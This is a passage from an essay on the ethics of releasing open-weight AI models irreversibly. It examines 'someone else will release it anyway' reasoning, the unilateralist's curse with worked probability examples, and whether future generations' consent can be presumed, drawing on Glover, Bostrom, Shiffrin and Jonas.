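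Competition can also delay deployment. When testing is unreliable and the systems are similar, a firm may wait for its rival to go first and see whether anything goes wrong. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of danger rises, the firms go from rushing to waiting for each other, and eventually neither would deploy early even if they could coordinate.

Choi and colleagues assume, however, that a firm can withdraw a system that proves unsafe. A firm can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has released. If withdrawal is impossible, they note, a firm gains nothing from what it learns by deploying early. Such a firm should be more reluctant to go first, provided it has to pay for the harm, but most of the harm from open weights would fall on other people. Choi and colleagues also suggest public support for open-weight AI to reduce the advantage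 of being first. A policy that slowed the race between closed systems in this way could therefore lead to more irreversible releases.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance led by the United States, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with what he took to be their reasoning, that "the genie is out of the bottle", which would leave little point in arguing about whether one more company should publish. But in AISI's tests the following month, the best open model matched closed models from the previous November and February, which were weaker than Mythos. Uren wrote as though open models had already caught up with Mythos, when they were only likely to do so soon.

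The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that someone else will do it if he refuses. The same defence of an AI release requires that someone else would publish an equivalent model at about the same time, that the releaser's own publication has no further effects, and that an act that makes no difference cannot be wrong.

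A releaser can rarely be certain that someone else would publish. Suppose it is 90% sure, and the model carries a 10% risk of disaster. There is still a 10% chance that nobody else would have published, so its decision adds one percentage point of risk on average. That is the most risk laboratory A would accept from any model. The releaser is also a poor judge of how likely someone else is to publish, because it has a commercial reason to believe the probability is high. In June 2019, Leahy might have seemed certain to publish if others didn't, but by July he was no longer going to.

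The scientist's case also differs from a release because only one person can have the job. If he takes it, he keeps out someone who might have done the work more eagerly. A laboratory that publishes a model does not stop others from publishing theirs. It may reduce a rival's incentive to publish, but it may also give the rival a better model to build on. "Better us than them" is therefore a weaker argument for a release than for a job, since the world may well get both releases.

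Even if someone else would certainly release a similar model, the release date matters. If a rival would have published in three months, releasing now gives everyone who is preparing three months less. Three months is trivial compared with the centuries for which the model will be available, but much of the danger from a hacking model may come in the early months, before people have repaired their software.

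Small differences can also add up. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even when that share is too small to notice. Similarly, ten companies might each publish a model two weeks earlier than it would otherwise have appeared, with each release building on the one before. Each company could say that defenders lost only two weeks because of it, but together the releases may have taken several months from them.

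Every permissive laboratory can also cite the others. Suppose D and E both publish the same model on the same day, and each says that the other would have done it anyway. Excusing them both would mean that nobody is responsible for a release that both chose to make. If each was determined to publish whatever the other did, then each is right about the other, but this only means that two laboratories were willing to take the risk. If each published only because it expected the other to, they could have held back together, like the two firms that rush although both would rather wait, and each owed the other at least an attempt to find out whether that was possible.

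The remaining claim is that an act cannot be wrong if it makes no difference. Glover, who judged acts largely by their consequences, was prepared to accept this when a replacement is certain and there are no side effects, though he thought side effects were easy to overlook. Others reject the claim altogether. Glover discusses a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which says that a person can let lies come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. On this view, a scientist should refuse to make the weapons even if somebody else will make the same ones. Glover worried that people who hold this view could put their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare.

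However that dispute is settled, a releaser who uses the excuse gives up credit for the benefits of the release, because a company that would have published an equivalent model anyway would have supplied those too. Z.ai could not consistently take credit for giving small security teams "an open shield" and also say that its release made no difference to attackers. It could say that it brought both the benefits and the harms forward, but then it would have to weigh the benefits of an earlier release against the harms, which the excuse was supposed to make unnecessary.

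### Could inevitability give a releaser standing?

Suppose none of these doubts applied, and a rival was certain to publish an identical model the same afternoon. It would then be hard to blame the releaser for the harm that followed, but that would not show that the decision was the releaser's to make.

In the earlier example, a man sells his brother's car without asking. If thieves were certain to take it that night, he may have done his brother a favour by selling it in the afternoon and handing over the money. But the thieves' plans did not make him the owner. He was justified because there was an emergency, he had no time to ask, and the sale saved something for his brother. If there had been time to telephone first, he should have done so.

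A release seldom meets those conditions. When a laboratory publishes first because a rival is about to publish, it usually doesn't protect the people who will live with the result, since the rival can still publish. Publishing first might help them by giving defenders a head start, but the laboratory can also do that by sharing the model with selected defenders and keeping the weights private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

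The claim that someone else would release the model anyway also doesn't show that any one laboratory is the right party to decide, because every laboratory able to publish could make the same claim. So could a thief who had stolen the weights and expected the developer to publish them the following week.

A releaser might answer that if another laboratory was about to release a similar model, the outcome was already settled, so there was no decision left to make and the release took nothing from anyone. This is partly right, since later generations would soon have lost the option of a world without the model anyway. But they would have lost it only because the other laboratory was also ready to act without asking them, and that laboratory's lack of authority to decide for them doesn't give the releaser any. The releaser also still chooses the date, how much to test and how much warning to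 give. Those choices affect people now, including a hospital that could have used another three months to install its updates.

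## The unilateralist's curse

Laboratories A to E agreed about how dangerous a model was but disagreed about how much danger to accept. Real laboratories can also disagree about the danger itself. Suppose five laboratories want only what is best for everyone and would accept the same risks, but each has to estimate for itself whether publishing a model would do more good than harm. The laboratory with the most favourable estimate will publish, and the most favourable of five estimates is usually too favourable. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each follows its own judgment, as a group they will take such steps too often.

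One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

### How more laboratories make a mistake more likely

The unilateralist's curse takes its name from the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. Even if the bidders are right on average, the winner has probably paid too much. That mistake mostly harms the bidder, but a laboratory that overestimates the value of a release harms other people too.

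In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, V* is the true value of a release, which is negative if the release would do more harm than good. Each laboratory's estimate equals V* plus its own random error, and the laboratory publishes if its estimate is above zero. Suppose V* is negative, and let p be the chance that any one laboratory still gets an estimate above zero. Each laboratory then has a 1 − p chance of holding back. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N laboratories hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

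For example, let V* be −1 and let the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with about two thirds of errors between −1 and +1. A laboratory misjudges this release only if its error is greater than +1, so p is about 0.16, or roughly one in six. The chance that at least one laboratory makes this mistake is about 50% with four laboratories, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

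As the number of laboratories grows, their average estimate stays close to −1 but the highest estimate rises, even though no laboratory has become more careless. The most optimistic of five laboratories would on average value this release at about +0.16, and the most optimistic of twenty at about +0.87.

One laboratory's mistake rarely keeps a good model from the public, because another laboratory can still release it. If V* is +1, each laboratory has the same 16% chance of misjudging the release, but all five do so only about once in 10,000 cases. Very harmful releases are less likely than mildly harmful ones because fewer laboratories mistake them for good ones. At least one of the five would publish a model with a value of −0.5 about 84% of the time and one with a value of −2 about 11% of the time, though an 11% chance may still be far too high if the harm is great enough.

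### Talking, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this situation that cares about the common good should lower its likelihood of acting alone by enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is to talk to the others, as Connor Leahy did before deciding not to publish his copy of GPT-2. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay for people who campaign for AI systems that might have feelings, shows how much such checks could help. If ten organisations each judge a plan correctly 90% of the time, the chance that all ten reject a bad one is only 35%. If criticism from inside and outside cuts each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance rises to 74%. But talking takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. They may also still disagree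 after sharing all their evidence.

An actor that cannot talk to the others can adjust its own estimate of the release's value. Sensible bidders at an auction do this by bidding less than they think the item is worth. A laboratory should ask what the release would be worth if its own decision were the one that mattered. Its decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, which would probably mean the others have seen something discouraging.

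Bostrom and colleagues work out how cautious this should make each laboratory, assuming that the true values of possible releases also follow a standard normal distribution. If only one laboratory could publish, it should do so whenever its estimate is above zero. If two could, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, for one above 1. With four laboratories and a release worth −1, this caution cuts the chance of a wrongful release from about 50% to 9%. However, the chance that all four hold back a release worth +1 rises from less than 0.1% to 6%.

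The same reasoning applies to the timing of a release. If a laboratory is about to publish eight months before anyone else would, it should treat the others' delay as some evidence that it is too early. The essay on digital minds makes the same argument about starting a campaign. The laboratory should worry less about publishing a week ahead of its rivals.

Finally, an actor can keep its own opinion and let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". The actor might follow existing laws and customs, or help organise a vote among everyone able to take the step and accept the result. If no vote is possible, it might try to imagine how one would go. Scientists have sometimes set up a new procedure for this, as American microbiologists did when they paused some genetic research in 1974. Bostrom and colleagues point out that relying on national law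 only moves the problem to governments, because the most optimistic one then decides for everyone.

The choice of procedure makes a large difference. The figures below are for five laboratories with the same independent errors as before.

| Who decides | Chance that a release worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a release worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory | 58% | 0.01% |
| One laboratory, picked in advance | 16% | 16% |
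| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| All five, using the average of their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| All five, each with a veto | 0.01% | 58% |

### Why the tallest should not decide

Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of picking one decider in advance. Whenever several people could take the same step, the tallest decides for all of them. If the heads of five laboratories followed this rule, their chance of publishing a model worth −1 would fall from 58% to 16%, which is the chance that any single judge gets it wrong. The rule requires no discussion, and Bostrom and colleagues find that it does nearly as well as the calculated thresholds.

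Letting the tallest actor decide works because height has nothing to do with optimism. Choosing the oldest or the first in alphabetical order would work equally well, but choosing the most eager would bring the curse back in full.

Bostrom and colleagues do not recommend the rule. They note that the tallest person may be biased or mistaken and that few people would ever accept the rule. The rule also shows that a decision can become more reliable without the decider gaining any right to make it. Suppose the tallest of the five runs laboratory E and decides to publish. If a hospital asks why the decision was E's, E can truthfully reply that its chief executive is the tallest of the five and that letting the tallest decide prevents many mistakes. The hospital might agree about the mistakes and still think height is a ridiculous reason for E to decide how much danger the hospital's patients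 face.

Raz's test, whether people would do better by following someone's instructions, does not give the tallest more authority than this. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), an earlier version of the article, compares its norms with Raz's account. The other four laboratories would serve the common good better by obeying the tallest than by each going its own way, but they would do equally well by obeying the shortest. They have a reason to agree on someone, as drivers have a reason to agree on a side of the road, but that reason favours nobody in particular. Whatever authority the tallest has over the other laboratories comes from their acceptance of the rule, which the hospital never accepted.

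A less reliable body can also have a better claim to decide. A panel of five experts might judge releases more accurately than an elected parliament, but many people would still want the parliament to have the last word. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that try to work out the best outcome for everybody without involving them. Such a system might fail because it cannot predict how people will respond, but the paper argues that acting without their participation would be illegitimate "even where prediction might succeed".

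A majority vote is more reliable than the judgment of the most optimistic laboratory and sounds much fairer, but somebody has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the actors who are able to take the action, partly because they are usually easy to identify, but leave the question open. They also consider adding everyone competent to judge, or everyone the action would affect, which would extend the vote beyond the laboratories.

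They also point out that a vote among those able to take the step may be skewed from the start, because it leaves out people who could have developed the ability but decided early on that the step was a bad idea. For example, a company that refused to train a model for hacking because it thought such models too dangerous would have no vote on whether to publish one, while companies without that worry would.

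There is also a case for denying a vote to capable actors who would ignore the result. If four countries agree to abide by a vote on cooling the planet and a fifth intends to go ahead regardless, the fifth would help restrict the others without accepting any restriction itself. The same applies to a laboratory that wants a vote but has already decided to publish.

If a few scientists know how to make HIV spread through the air, they cannot let the public vote on whether to publish the method without revealing it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the scientists could instead imagine how informed outsiders would vote. Laboratories can do better with model weights, because outsiders can test a model on the developer's servers without receiving the files. A new training method is more like the HIV case, because anyone who understands it well enough to judge it may also be able to use it.

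### Would rational laboratories avoid the curse?

The model assumes that each laboratory acts on its own estimate without considering what the others' inaction implies. A fully rational laboratory would consider it, so the curse might be a problem only for naive actors.

Suppose that any of fifteen laboratories could publish the same model, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the good it might do is as great as the harm. Each laboratory runs a private test that gives the right answer 75% of the time. If every laboratory with a favourable result publishes, a bad model will be published 99% of the time. But a laboratory's choice matters only if the other fourteen don't publish. If they would all have published on a favourable result, then their not publishing means that there are fourteen unfavourable results against its one favourable result, so it shouldn't publish either.

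But if all fifteen reason like this and never publish, the others' silence no longer reveals anything about their tests, and the laboratory should trust its own result and publish after all. The solution is for each laboratory with a favourable result to publish only some of the time. Call that chance x. The right value of x makes the laboratory indifferent between publishing and holding back, which requires a good model and a bad one to be equally likely when its own test is favourable and nobody else has published:

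0.75 × (1 − 0.75x)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25x)^14

The left side represents a good model, where each of the other laboratories gets a favourable result with probability 0.75 and then publishes with probability x. The right side represents a bad model. The solution is x ≈ 0.15, so each laboratory with a favourable result should publish about 15% of the time. The game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied the same kind of reasoning to juries in 1998, and Bostrom and colleagues outlined in a footnote to their 2013 paper a version where the signal is right 75% of the time.

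This lowers the chance that somebody publishes a bad model from 99% to about 43%, and the chance stays close to that even with a thousand laboratories. So a group of well-meaning actors is not bound to make the mistake, however large it is. But 43% is still high, and the laboratories would now fail to publish a good model about 18% of the time. Even the tallest-decides rule would do slightly better overall, with a 25% chance of each mistake. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, because it draws on what all the laboratories know, which none of them can work out by reasoning alone.

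It is also rare, as economists have found in simpler settings. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines experiments that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994, in which a buyer bids for something whose value only the seller knows. In a version where buyers are tempted to bid too much, a fully rational buyer would have bid about 3.00, but participants bid 3.78 on average. In a version where they are tempted to bid too little, the rational bid was about 1.00 and the average was 0.74. When neither temptation was present, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational amount. Participants could evidently do the arithmetic, but they did not allow enough for what the seller's acceptance would imply about the item's value.

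Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 people. Elected politicians, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imagined scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In each case, participants shared a goal but had different information, and any one of them could make a risky event happen for everybody.

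People often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. This usually led them to act too often. But they also did not want to be solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back from a step that looked worthwhile. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, this reluctance led to fewer mistaken actions.

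In *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of one of these games, each player receives a private clue that a prize is in box A or box B and is told the chance that the clue is right. The group opens A unless at least one player chooses B. Baldava estimates that players in groups of three wanted to be about 76% sure before choosing B, close to the best threshold of 75%. The best threshold rises to about 90% for ten players and 97% for fifty, but the players' own threshold hardly rose. If fifty players all chose B whenever they were at least 77% sure, the group would wrongly open B about 94% of the time when the prize was in A. With a threshold of 97%, this would happen about 6% of the time.

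A larger prize made the players more careful. Baldava estimates that they wanted to be about four percentage points surer when the prize was a dollar than when it was a cent, although the size of the prize doesn't affect the best threshold.

These results give some hope about the most advanced AI models, since only a few companies can build one and all of them know the stakes are high. But nobody in the experiments had a product to sell, and in a real company the responsibility may not rest on any one person. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* gives the example of a doctor who records that her colleagues confirmed a diagnosis, which protects her against regret and a malpractice charge. An executive who gets a release approved by a board and several committees may feel similarly protected.

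### Ellsberg and other dissenters

The most awkward evidence against the principle of conformity comes from history, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone most contemporaries would have stopped if they could. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most other officials with access to the study presumably thought leaking it would be wrong. If Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among everyone with access, he would have kept quiet.

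Bostrom and colleagues reply that Ellsberg could have imagined a larger vote that included the American public, who might well have wanted to know. This reply makes Ellsberg's leak consistent with the principle but weakens the principle, because a releaser can usually imagine an electorate that would support it. Z.ai might have imagined a vote among the small security teams that wanted better tools, while its critics imagined one among the hospitals. An imaginary vote can still help an honest actor notice that it is unusually optimistic, but others have little reason to trust the result.

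They also suggest that the historical record may be misleading, because people remember the rebels who were right better than those who were wrong. If scholars used to be much too deferential, the curse may have done some good by counteracting that. In the 2013 version, they discuss Galileo, who might have had to obey the Church under the principle, and call this implication embarrassing. They add that past rebels may simply have been lucky. Those rebels were all in effect betting that science and invention would turn out well, so their successes may amount to one lucky bet rather than thousands of separate ones. If so, the record is weak evidence about what will happen next.

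*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, answers that the pressure to conform is as strong as ever. It argues that dissenters still risk losing money, promotions or their freedom, and that a principle of conformity would give them one more obstacle. The essay lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom.

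Few of these cases resemble an irreversible AI release. The curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, and Tubman did not share a goal with the slaveholders. One commenter on the essay made the same point about other examples. Any hospital that disliked Semmelweis's advice could stop following it. Tubman and Ellsberg also took most of the risk themselves, whereas a company that publishes a dangerous model may profit from it while other people bear the danger.

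The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but claims that well-meaning people who act alone are at most a minor factor there. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a counterexample. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb, and at first he told nobody. After war broke out he feared that Germany would build one, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He plainly meant well, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

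### Institutions, shared errors and profit

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks societies already manage the problem in many fields. A city could probably afford to start cooling the planet, but it is hard to imagine one doing so against the rest of the world's wishes. Countries would negotiate first and share their information and estimates. In some fields, people even benefit from one another's overconfidence. Most new businesses fail, for example, but we are still better off because so many people try.

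Armstrong's best example is a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. She should usually pass it on for further testing, even if she is more optimistic than her colleagues, because later trials exist to catch any mistake. But once a laboratory has published a model's weights, no later check can stop the release.

He thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. By 2026 there was more regulation than when he wrote, but it seems to have had little effect on Z.ai's decision about GLM-5.3.

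The model also wrongly treats the laboratories' errors as independent. Laboratories read the same papers, use many of the same tests and hire from the same universities, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. This weakens the curse but also makes majority voting less reliable. If the errors of any two laboratories have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five publishes a model worth −1 falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority vote gets it wrong rises from 3% to about 11%. If the errors were identical, five laboratories would be no better than one. A commenter on the essay about dissenters gives the example of a population in which 90% take their opinion from one guru, so the majority has no more information than the guru does.

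Commercial motives make the problem worse. Everyone in the model tries to serve the common good, but a company may want to publish because it needs customers. Suppose the hope of profit makes every laboratory overestimate the value of a release by 1. Each then has a 50% chance of favouring a release worth −1, and the chance that at least one of five publishes it rises to 97%. Voting no longer solves the problem, since a majority would be wrong half the time. A laboratory may also knowingly put profit ahead of the public, in which case better information about the public good would not change its mind.

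The profit motive also makes it harder to learn from what other companies do. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, its decision was some evidence that publishing a model of comparable ability was dangerous. But Anthropic sells access to closed models and might have kept the weights private anyway, so the evidence was weaker than it would have been from a company with no commercial reason to withhold them.

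### When one actor can block

The model also applies in reverse, and Bostrom and colleagues treat such cases as the same curse. If every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will turn down too many good proposals. In a Norse myth, for example, the ruler of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses and he has to stay.

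"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the United Nations Security Council as a modern example of the curse. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Members often act out of national interest, but they may also sincerely disagree about what is best. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks.

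If five well-meaning laboratories each had a veto, they would have a 58% chance of rejecting a release worth +1. They would have the same chance of publishing a release worth −1 if any of them could act alone. A majority vote among the five would make either mistake only 3% of the time. People who want a panel to approve AI releases should therefore be wary of giving every member a veto.

The two mistakes may still differ in their consequences. A panel that wrongly rejects a release can reverse its decision the following month, but a laboratory cannot take back a model it has published. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority for a dangerous release. It is a weaker reason for vetoes, because delay can also do permanent harm. For instance, a patient could be permanently harmed when attackers exploit a flaw that the hospital could have found first with the model.

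### What the curse can and cannot show about standing

Because of the unilateralist's curse, good intentions and careful study of the evidence are not enough to justify a release, though companies often cite them. An honest and competent laboratory can still be the one that happened to make the largest error. If other laboratories could have published something similar and chose not to, the one that did owes the people affected an explanation of what it knows that the others did not.

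The curse does not show that a releaser lacks the right to decide, because people who have that right can also be subject to it. Suppose five sisters inherit a house and agree in writing that any one of them may sell it for them all. The sister who most underestimates its value will probably accept an offer first, and the price will probably be too low. She still has the right to sell, though it would be wise to ask her sisters first what they think the house is worth.

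Avoiding the curse would not give a releaser standing to decide for others, either. If only one laboratory in the world could build a certain model, the curse would not arise, but the hospital would have at least as much reason to ask why that laboratory should decide for it. The hospital would still have had no say if five laboratories could build the model and all voted to publish it, even though they would probably be right about the facts.

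The curse also assumes that everyone agrees on what a good result would be. Averaging estimates can correct factual errors but cannot settle whose priorities should count. People not yet born also have no estimates to contribute.

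## Consent of people not yet born

People not yet born cannot consent to an AI release or estimate its value. Critics already often complain that AI companies act without the consent of living people. Steven Boykey Sidley's Daily Maverick column *Crossed Wires*, published after an AI summit in Delhi, quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that about six people are determining the future of eight billion "without their consent". It would at least be possible to poll those eight billion people, but not the people of 2126.

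The argument from consent is simple and appealing, but as it stands it would forbid a great deal that almost everyone accepts. Its premises are that nobody may impose a grave and unavoidable risk on other people without their consent, and that later generations cannot consent to anything we do today. Its conclusion is that a company that makes a dangerous irreversible release takes a decision that belonged to those generations, and has no standing to do so.

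### Risks that nobody agreed to

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has begun to lift, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström complains that AI companies, unlike the driver, have asked almost none of the people whose lives their models may endanger.

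Yet people routinely endanger one another without asking. Every driver puts pedestrians at slight risk, and airlines do not consult the people who live under their flight paths. Informed consent works in medicine because one patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, but nobody can refuse a release for themselves alone. Häggström reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's dilemma that hardly any large project could go ahead if everyone affected had a veto, but without vetoes some people will bear risks they never accepted. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which voters understand the risks. That might be enough for the living, but later generations will have no vote.

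We cannot require everyone's consent for every risk. Driving seems acceptable without it because the danger to each pedestrian is small, most pedestrians also benefit from traffic, drivers have to follow rules and carry insurance, and a city that changes its mind can close a street. Hansson has suggested more generally that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Later generations can gain from the risks we take, but they cannot collect damages from a company that dissolved a century earlier or undo an irreversible release. A grave, irreversible risk therefore needs a justification that they could accept, even though they cannot consent to it.

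Like people not yet born, infants and unconscious patients cannot consent, but doctors may still treat them. A guardian decides for them and must decide for their good. A hospital would not let a surgeon act as guardian if the surgeon's fee depended on the decision, and a laboratory that expects to profit from a release is in much the same position.

### Tacit, hypothetical and retrospective consent

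Philosophers who wanted to base government on consent met a similar problem long before AI, because most citizens had never agreed to be governed. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even just by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving his country. He compared Locke's view to claiming that a man carried onto a ship while asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

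Tacit consent can justify a risk to people who could easily have declined it. A company that downloads GLM-5.3 accepts that the model may have faults. Someone born in 2060 will be unable to leave a world that contains the model, so Hume's reply applies to her even more strongly than to the peasant. Using the model would not show consent to its release either, since a hospital, for example, might run it to defend itself against attackers who already have it.

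Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if someone could ask them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or generation. Someone who might turn out to be either a shareholder in Z.ai or a hospital patient a century later would not choose a rule that ignored the patient. Under a related test in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. The patient could reasonably reject a rule that let companies put hospitals at risk for a small profit, since she would lose far more under it than a company would lose without it.

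The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before I learned what it was worth, you still cannot make me sell it at that price on Wednesday. Similarly, if later generations would have agreed to a release, that helps show that the release was fair to them, but not that the laboratory was entitled to make it. Hypothetical consent is a stronger justification when nobody can ask for actual consent, as when an ambulance crew treats an unconscious man. But the crew can safely assume that he wants to live, whereas a laboratory can only guess how much risk later generations would accept.

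Retrospective consent is approval given after the act. A child who hated being vaccinated may later thank her parents, and her approval gives them some defence if they could predict it and were already responsible for her. Later generations' approval of an AI release would come decades too late to authorise it, and in 2026 the laboratory has only its own forecast that they will be grateful.

Even a correct forecast that later generations will be grateful would be weak evidence that the release was right. People who grow up with a technology build their work, friendships and tastes around it, and they may find life without it hard to imagine. People who grew up without it would probably be content too, so either group's gratitude is little evidence of which world is better. People killed by the release would not be there to give an opinion. Resentment would be stronger evidence, because people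 who condemned the release would be doing so despite having grown up with the technology.

People can also confuse being glad of an act with being glad to exist. Many people alive today were born only because the Second World War brought their grandparents together, and they can be glad to be alive without approving of the war. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a man who wrote to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when she had him. His early years had been hard, but his life was now well worth living, and he was outraged by the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit thought it would still have been better if the man's mother had waited and had a different child later.

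### Shiffrin's gold bullion

The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin wrote about welcome but uninvited risks in a 1999 article on procreation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'*, a course handout on the article, introduces its problem with a boy who has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. The problem is whether anyone has harmed him and whether he may claim damages.

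Shiffrin compares such cases with an imaginary one. A rich man, Wealthy, wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, who are comfortably off but would welcome more money. He cannot land there or speak to them, so he flies over and drops gold cubes worth $5 million each. He tries hard not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks the arm of a man named Unlucky. Unlucky keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall. He is not sure that he would have agreed to the risk if asked, and he thinks his hesitation would have been reasonable. Shiffrin argues that Wealthy had no right to impose this risk on other people and has to answer to Unlucky for the injury.

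Shiffrin contrasts Wealthy with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while pulling him out of danger. The rescuer does nothing wrong, because the rescue saves the man from a worse injury. Wealthy only enriches people who were already doing well. In Shiffrin's view, we may sometimes harm people without their consent to save them from greater harm, but not to give them a "pure" benefit, one that does not remove or prevent a harm. She gives four reasons for distrusting a guess that someone would have consented to such a benefit: nobody suffers greatly if we do nothing, the harm may be severe if we act, the person cannot easily escape it, and the guess is not based on anything we know about that particular person.

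A release that mainly offers cheaper software but creates a serious danger has all four features. It is also worse than dropping the bullion in one way. Unlucky received the gold that hit him, but when a model makes attacks easier, the patient who loses her treatment may not have gained from the cheaper software.

But a rule that no benefit, however large, can excuse an unconsented risk would be too strict. If Wealthy's gold had only a one in a million chance of scratching someone and could do nothing worse, hardly anyone would object. Shiffrin's case is persuasive because the injury is serious and the islanders do not need the money. Many of the hoped-for benefits of AI are also not pure in her sense, because they would prevent great harm, as a cure for cancer would. A laboratory that expected its model to produce such a cure could compare itself to the rescuer, but it would have to show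 that the cure depended on publishing the weights and not merely on having the model.

### Jonas on betting with what belongs to others

In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that earlier ethics had assumed that the human condition was fixed and that people's actions had only short-range effects. He thought modern technology had made both assumptions false. He developed a new ethics from this argument in a 1979 book, published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

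For Jonas, every action is partly a bet, because nobody fully controls its consequences. Our lives are so entangled that we inevitably bet with some of what belongs to others. I may gamble away my own savings, and I may even take small chances with yours when I drive past your house, but I may not stake everything you have. Jonas allows one exception, in a passage that Gabriel (2018) reprints in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*. We may sometimes stake all of other people's interests on their behalf to avert the greatest evil, but never to bring about the greatest good, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He has in mind a statesman who risks his whole nation in war because it would otherwise face destruction.

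He then argues that this exception does not cover great technological ventures, because their purpose is to keep improving on what we already have, not to save us from something unbearable. He accepts that a statesman may risk his nation to save it, but holds that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in Claremont Review of Books, *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*), even to avert a great evil.

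The physicists of the Manhattan Project came close to this limit in 1945. Häggström recounts that they had to consider whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but nobody was certain of it when the test went ahead. Jonas's exception might have covered a gamble with the physicists' own country in wartime, but it would not have covered a gamble with all life on Earth.

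GLM-5.3 is far from that limit. It threatens at most some people's lives and many people's data, while a world war puts people's whole existence at stake. Jonas's ban would apply to a model that gave real help to someone trying to start a pandemic.

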